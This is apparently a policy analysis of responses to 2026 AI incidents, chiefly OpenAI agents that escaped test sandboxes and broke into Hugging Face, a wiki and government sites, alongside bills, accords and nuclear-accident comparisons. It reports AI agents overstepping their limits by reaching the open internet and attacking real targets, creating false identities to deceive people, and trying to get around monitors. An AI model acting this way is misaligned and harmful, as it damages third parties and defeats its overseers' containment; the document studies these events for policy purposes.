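| 4 September | OpenAI agents make about 17,000 posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers revealed it |
| 9 September | OpenAI agents reach at least 12 more websites | Outside researchers revealed it |
| 25 September | An OpenAI agent gets online during a test | OpenAI had already tightened its security |
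| 26 September | Companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents | Many are failed attempts or caused no known harm |

AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack but not how they could use the open internet. The agents created false identities and sent deceptive emails to real people. AISI's monitoring detected this on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to stop all its cyber tests on 23 July, but AISI, which is staffed by specialists, went ahead with a risky one.

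The wiki incident was more odd than harmful. The site, for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, the day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Later in September, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website, leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and behaved unexpectedly on US government sites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the US cases appear to have involved only public information.

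The incident disclosed on 25 September was the most awkward for OpenAI. On 18 August, the company had announced better security and monitoring for its sandboxes. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since the improvements (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company again paused training of its most capable models, this time without setting a date to resume.

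### What the numbers count

The largest incident count is also the hardest to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cites sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These ranged from escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites to trying unsuccessfully to get around a monitor. Some occurred in the real world and others in tests designed to make models misbehave. Most had caused no known harm.

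Anthropic's July review used a much stricter standard, counting only unauthorised access to a real organisation. It found six such runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 break-ins would take 235 million runs, but Mills's sources said companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs, or more. Almost all of the tens of thousands must therefore be milder than a break-in. A looser standard easily produces large numbers. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox 1.5% of the time, though those tasks could not be solved any other way. A million such runs would yield 15,000 attempts.

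The totals also depend on what is counted. AISI's 19 actions came from what its researchers called "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Anthropic's six runs amount to three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company.

Several cases also shared a cause. Irregular, which tests models for several developers, ran the environment behind Anthropic's three cases, Meta's case and one of OpenAI's. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters Meta's was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed. Three failures from one misconfigured environment are therefore only slightly stronger evidence that companies cannot contain their models than a single failure would be. They are better evidence about the models, because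 three companies trained them separately and all of them attacked real targets when a mistake put them online.

Some experts thought the incidents revealed more about people than about AI. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. That explanation fits the Irregular cases well but not the Hugging Face attack, in which the models found their own way out. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), denied that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue, since it was asked to do something and cheated. His objection to the word "rogue" is fair, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way.

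The growing count also made the problem seem to be getting worse every week, but most of the newly reported incidents dated from the same spring and summer. Much of what OpenAI disclosed in September had happened before 20 July, when it shut down the agents attacking Hugging Face. The escape of 20 September, however, showed that the first round of repairs had not been enough.

The record is also incomplete. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised a framework. Until companies use the same one, a developer that searches thoroughly and publishes everything will look more dangerous than one that does neither.

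### Bills that were already written

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. The sponsors said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that the bill addressed problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and by the government's use of export law in June to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

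The first of these cannot be the origin of the bill. Lieu's office posted a text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack. The June episode could have influenced the bill, and Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting that month.

The text also fits the Hugging Face attack badly. It defines a "covered incident" as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, as did the cases from Anthropic, Meta and AISI. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the models have left it, but someone drafting a bill in response to the attack would be unlikely to leave that unclear.

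The FRONTIER Act has a similar history. It was introduced within days of the disclosure, but it was drawn from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes lawmakers as on edge about models' hacking abilities before the incident. The alarm gave both bills publicity and a strong example. It may also have affected when their sponsors introduced them, much as the fake Biden call affected the date of the FCC's ruling more than its content. Unlike the FCC, the sponsors needed the rest of Congress to agree, and neither bill had become law by early December.

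### Letters, pauses and a pact

| Date in 2026 | Response | Rung of the response ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Attention |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Voluntary, by the company |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | Attention |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Voluntary, by the company |
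| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 November | Britain proposes an international compact | Attention |
| 3 December | White House announces deadlines for auditors | Voluntary |

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic. They asked how each company monitored agents during tests and what it had changed since the break-ins, and they called for congressional hearings. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reports that the Trump administration had said very little in public about the incidents. Three days before the letters, Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". A group of Republican state attorneys general was also concerned and had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack.

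In early August the White House was discussing a voluntary testing scheme with AI companies. Trump's June order had already told agencies to build one, so the talks weren't necessarily a response to the attack.

Pressure also came from inside the industry. More than 1,100 technology workers and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the pace of AI development. By late September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Mills attributes executives' calls to the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed, though Amodei was already asking for mandatory outside testing before the attack.

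OpenAI's pauses are more convincing than the calls, because the company had to give something up. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training around the end of August, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But four days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

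That same day, 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

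The accord came only three days after Mills's report, and six rival companies probably needed longer than that to agree on even one page. The months of incidents before the report are a more plausible cause. But the administration opposed regulation and faced several bills in Congress, so it also had reason to want a voluntary pact whether or not it was worried about agents. Less than a week before the accord, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

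The accord became more specific in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but compliance is still voluntary.

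### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Union could act under an existing law, the AI Act. Its power to enforce the act's rules on AI models began, by coincidence, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

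If the investigations go ahead, they will be the strongest government response to the incidents and a direct result of them. They may still fail. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) mentions lawyers who argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem. Legislators in both places tried not to discourage testing, and then the tests caused harm.

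Britain's response is harder to tie to the agents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The events of the summer could have prompted the part about incidents, but Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, which none of those incidents involved. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September, so for now the proposal is also a reason to delay domestic legislation.

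Condon reports that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information on AI dangers. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) described a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. One would expect governments to want such a channel after a summer of incidents, though the two countries also worried about military AI and cyber attacks.

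They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). The September channel is therefore the most specific result, and it only helps governments learn about incidents.

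### Stronger bills, but no law

Congress's proposals had become tougher by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them, the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

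| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would put the heaviest burden on developers that want to release a model. But several of the summer's incidents involved models that were still in testing, so approval before release would have come too late to prevent them. The Hugging Face attack involved a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SAFE AI Act fits these events better, because evaluators inside a company could watch its tests, and liability would give the company a reason to contain them. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.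 However, it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The changes to the FRONTIER Act are better evidence of a shift in opinion than its introduction was. The June draft barred state regulation for three years, but the later version keeps stronger state laws in force. The power to block a model also goes beyond anything in the state laws the June draft was modelled on. The agent incidents were the most visible development between the two versions, but OpenAI also announced its first Critical cyber rating in that period, and state officials had their own reasons to oppose a ban on state laws. The incidents probably contributed to the changes, but nobody can say how much.

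None of these proposals had become law by early December, nearly five months after the disclosure, and the incidents had not led to any other new binding rule in the United States, the EU or Britain. The binding rules that applied to frontier developers, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, were all older than the Hugging Face attack.

### Urgency or habituation?

In late September Altman still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, but the milder cases that followed seem to have moved the White House more. A government responding only to the worst event would have reacted most strongly in the summer. The White House was almost silent in August and gathered the companies to sign an accord after weeks of the milder cases.

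This does not show that the number of incidents was what mattered. The September cases reached government websites and users' private images, which gave officials and the public more direct reasons to care than an attack on a company few voters had heard of. The 20 September escape also weakened the easiest excuse for inaction, that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Part of the September response may also have been a delayed reaction to the events of July.

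The first incident had more effect on what people knew. That alarm led companies to find warning signs they had never noticed, including one from April. Without it, Anthropic might not have reviewed its test runs when it did, and outsiders would have had less reason to look for traces of OpenAI's agents.

Some direct evidence suggests that repetition brought urgency. CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports that on 6 August, after the disclosures from Anthropic, AISI and Meta, Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made it necessary to pass the kill-switch bill that year. Sponsors usually see events as support for their bills, so his argument is weak evidence on its own. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the Axios figure led to new calls for government action. OpenAI's second pause, which had no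 end date, is stronger evidence because the incident that led to it was far less harmful than the one that led to the first.

The evidence of habituation is weaker. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expected later incidents to be less severe, and they may be right. The company also said it expected to pause again as AI advances. Repeated pauses could be a healthy habit, like an airline grounding a plane for inspection, but they could also make each pause less alarming to officials, who may come to see agents breaking out of tests as a normal part of building AI.

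## Which features of a warning went with a response

The AI cases differ in many ways besides whether the warning came gradually or all at once. Some involved harm to identifiable people, and in some an official already had the power to act. Writers on AI policy have published two lists of conditions that a warning must meet before it leads to action, and the cases since 2022 offer a rough test of both.

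### Two lists of conditions

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI development published the first list in 2026. They asked whether a warning shot could persuade the world not to build AI far more capable than people, and they set eight conditions. The event must be likely and come early enough for a response to help. It must be visceral, so that people feel it as well as understand it. It must be sudden, because people get used to gradual change, and unexpected, because people seldom rethink their beliefs when something they predicted comes true. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI caused it. It must produce a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more of it, and somebody must have a workable response available.

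A pandemic started with AI's help could meet some of these conditions and fail others. It would be visceral and sudden, but showing that a chatbot had helped somebody design the virus would be even harder than establishing where COVID-19 came from, which scientists still disagree about. Governments might also respond by funding more AI for vaccine research. The advocates conclude that a warning shot may never lead to an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

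The advocates illustrate the visceral condition with two cyber attacks. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The advocates infer that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. But Americans may remember the second attack simply because it affected Americans.

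The second list comes from a comparison of historical crises, including the ozone hole and COVID-19, and covers only international agreements. Its five conditions are an existing institution that can bring countries together, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment between governments, and a solution ready to use.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two nuclear accidents show how these conditions might work. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, but no treaty followed.

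On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and contaminated much of Europe. Soviet officials said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, countries adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the first entered into force a month later.

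Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl spread fallout across borders and angered many governments at once. The Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty quickly.

Three Mile Island did reveal a gap in international law, so the comparison goes too far in treating it as a purely domestic problem. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, the United States tried from 1981 to 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency response. Many countries thought a convention would intrude on their national affairs, and some were content with voluntary guidelines. The foreword to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) traces the work on such guidelines to a meeting of experts in June 1982. After Chernobyl, experts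 used the guidelines to draft two new conventions in under a month. The IAEA and much of the solution therefore existed before the accident, which mainly changed what governments would accept. It also exposed the weakness of voluntary guidelines, because the Soviet Union had not followed them.

The conventions covered what countries should do after an accident and did nothing to prevent one. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards with inspections, but the United States and others objected that these would infringe on national sovereignty. A later GAO report found that compliance with international safety standards was still voluntary, and countries did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994. The notification convention set no numerical threshold for reporting a release. The US State Department argued that officials with poor data would struggle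 to calculate whether a release had passed one. France and Italy worried that without a threshold, a government could decide that a release was not significant and keep quiet, as the Soviet Union had.

Two accidents can't establish five conditions, especially when they differed in severity, politics and much else. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and had an equally clear cause, but it led only to a non-binding international action plan. Most of the damage stayed in Japan, which fits the five conditions, but the response may also have been weaker because countries already had the treaties they lacked in 1986.

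### Recognising a warning

Both lists assume that people can recognise a warning shot. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputes this in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened some of its users. Some people saw this as a sign of dangers to come, but others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and Sydney soon became a joke.

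Gwern thinks this will keep happening because an AI too weak to do real harm will look incompetent when it tries. A small child's threat to kill somebody is funny because we know that children nearly always grow up to be harmless adults, but nobody has comparable experience with AI. Some people also see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, while others see it as proof that the safeguards work. If each near miss had a 5% chance of becoming a disaster, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed (0.95²⁰), so a clean record is only weak evidence of safety.

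Some campaigners for a pause in AI development also argue that people need the right picture of the danger before the event. They imagine an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, ChatGPT worked as a warning for people with firm beliefs about what computers could not do, because it showed that those beliefs were wrong.

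However, people did recognise the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning shot. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that officials had often dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Within a week, the Washington think tank CNAS also called it a warning shot, in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). Gwern is right that the label is a judgement, but many people can make the same judgement and still disagree about what to do.

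### The case for preparing

Other writers think that harmless or limited failures are more likely than early AI safety researchers assumed, and that preparation can make them useful. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might try something before it is capable enough to succeed. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, and may fail in ways people notice. These writers suggest drafting policies in advance, agreeing on which findings would justify them, and being ready to explain an event before people settle on another interpretation.

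Preparation could also make gradual evidence easier to notice. In experiments led by Rachit Dubey, people saw climate change as more serious when they learned whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a rising temperature curve. AI testers could report whether a model can complete a whole attack. However, yes-or-no results leave out information and would be misleading if someone chose the cut-off for dramatic effect.

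Smaller accidents can be useful even if politicians ignore them. Aircraft investigators study crashes to learn what failed, and Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed its old test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

CNAS's proposals show the value and limits of preparation. Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the think tank could point to an existing bill on incident reporting. It could also cite three organisations' recommendations to raise the budget of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation from about $10 million a year to between $59 million and $100 million. The bill had not become law by early December.

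### The AI cases compared

The table covers the conditions that outsiders can check most easily. "Enforceable" means the top rung of the response ladder. The delay is the time from the public warning to the highest rung, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Case | Type | Attribution | Identifiable victim | Ready response | Highest rung | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Capability demonstration | Clear | No | Draft EU law | Enforceable | 44 months |
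| DeepSeek R1 | Capability demonstration | Clear | No | Powers to ban apps | Binding | Within 2 weeks of the market's fall |
| Fake Biden call | Incident | Clear | Biden and voters | Existing law | Enforceable | 18 days |
| School deepfakes | Incident | Clear | Yes | State laws to copy | Enforceable | 19 months |
| Grok images | Incident | Clear | Yes, mostly private people | Unused British offence, open EU bill | Enforceable | Weeks in Britain, 11 months in the EU |
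| Chatbot-related deaths | Incident | Disputed | Yes | Referrals to crisis lines | Enforceable | 7 to 12 months from the first US lawsuit |
| Safety tests | Evaluation result | Disputed | No | Company frameworks | Enforceable | No clear start |
| Astra's cyber rating | Evaluation result | Clear model, uncertain danger | No | OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | 1 day |
| Claude Mythos | Capability demonstration | Clear | No | Export-control powers | Binding for 18 days | 9 weeks |
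| Cryptography findings | Capability demonstration | Clear, with details secret | No | Post-quantum standards | Voluntary | Unknown, as warnings began in private |
| Agents' break-ins | Incident | Clear | Mostly organisations | Draft bills | Voluntary | 10 weeks |

Some kind of response was ready in every case, so the table can't show what happens when none is. But the kind of response affected how quickly institutions acted. The fake Biden call, DeepSeek, Grok in Britain, and Mythos each led to binding action within about ten weeks, and in all four cases officials used powers they already had. New legislation was slower. Even the EU's negotiators needed more than four months after the Grok scandal to agree on a ban.

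An existing law may not fit the event. LawAI, a legal research group, examined whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under rules for serious incidents. Three of the four categories of serious incident did not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI thought the attack might meet some of these requirements but was much less sure that it met them all.

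All four cases with identifiable individual victims led to enforceable rules. The agents, whose known victims were mostly organisations, had led only to voluntary commitments. But ChatGPT and the safety tests also led to enforceable rules, without a comparable victim. An identifiable victim therefore seems to make enforceable rules more likely, especially narrow rules against the harm that person suffered, but is not necessary.

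Clear attribution was less closely tied to a response than both lists suggest. Several cases with clear attribution drew weak responses, and legislators acted on the chatbot-related deaths and safety tests even though experts disputed what this evidence showed. The resulting laws were fairly mild, so uncertainty may affect how much a law requires more than whether it passes.

It may matter more whether people can identify someone who can stop the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but the industry showed no comparable restraint after new image generators were released. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that identifiable companies run self-driving cars, while anonymous users make deepfakes. Part of its evidence that companies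 reacted quickly is that incident reports did not change clearly after major events involving self-driving cars, but this would also be true if the events had no effect. The Grok scandal fits the explanation better, because governments could put pressure on one company over images that many anonymous users had requested.

### Opposition and competition

How much a response would burden powerful companies distinguishes strong responses from weak ones at least as well as any feature of the warnings. The telecoms industry supported the FCC's ruling, and California's frontier AI law mostly required what leading developers were already doing. The agent break-ins raised the harder question of whether companies should slow down or ask permission to continue.

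Comparisons in which the warning stayed the same are more useful evidence of how politics affected the response, because it is easy to call the politics favourable after a law has passed. Governor Newsom signed one chatbot bill and vetoed a stricter one on the same day, and President Trump signed the order that followed Mythos only after officials had shortened its review period.

Competition can also turn alarm into a reason to go faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AGI. The loser gets almost nothing, and a disaster hurts both, whoever causes it. If a warning makes disaster look worse, going first becomes less attractive, but so does letting the rival go first, and the two effects cancel out.

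A warning's effects on going first and on waiting no longer cancel out if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 5% chance of disaster if it goes first and a 10% chance if its rival does. A warning that adds 100 units to the expected damage from a disaster makes going first 5 units worse and waiting 10 units worse, which strengthens the case for going first. The paper concludes that a warning will slow the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

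OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that companies have more choices than this model allows. A company can stop for a few weeks without conceding the race, and it has a reputation to protect. But the model explains why the first list requires a backlash. DeepSeek's success gave American politicians another argument for competing with China. After the Hugging Face attack, an essay in Lawfare complained that OpenAI's apology also advertised how capable its models were.

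### Warnings that led to little

Some of the best evidence against both lists comes from events that the table leaves out because almost nobody responded to them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The cause was fairly clear, the harm was serious and the victims were real people, but the case drew little attention from the media or policymakers.

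The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack had more effect partly because OpenAI itself said it was important. By contrast, less well-known security firms revealed the details of the Mexican case. Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos could escape its testing environment, but did so in a 244-page document.

A warning publicized by a leading company can still draw little response. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news reached front pages, but the essay says that Washington's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. People had directed those attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target. By July, Mythos had also made officials more worried about AI and hacking. Either difference could explain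 why the later event had more effect.

The state laws on frontier AI are exceptions in the other direction. California acted without a sudden event or an identifiable victim, and the evidence was disputed. Someone using the first list would probably have predicted no enforceable law. The list's advocates could fairly reply that they were asking what would stop the development of superintelligence, which California's law is not meant to do.

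### What eleven cases cannot show

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only eleven cases. Many features occurred together, such as individual victims and narrow remedies. Someone who knows the outcome may also be too generous in judging whether a response was "ready" beforehand.

The cases are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. California's first frontier AI bill used a threshold from the US order that followed ChatGPT, and Mythos affected how officials saw the later break-ins.

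The newest cases have had the least time to produce laws. By early December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Four and a half months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's temporary block was almost the only binding measure governments had adopted in response. Senator Cruz had not yet introduced the Take It Down Act four and a half months after the school deepfakes. Some responses were still developing. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the government set up the information-sharing group that Trump's June order had called for. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give September's voluntary accord legal force.
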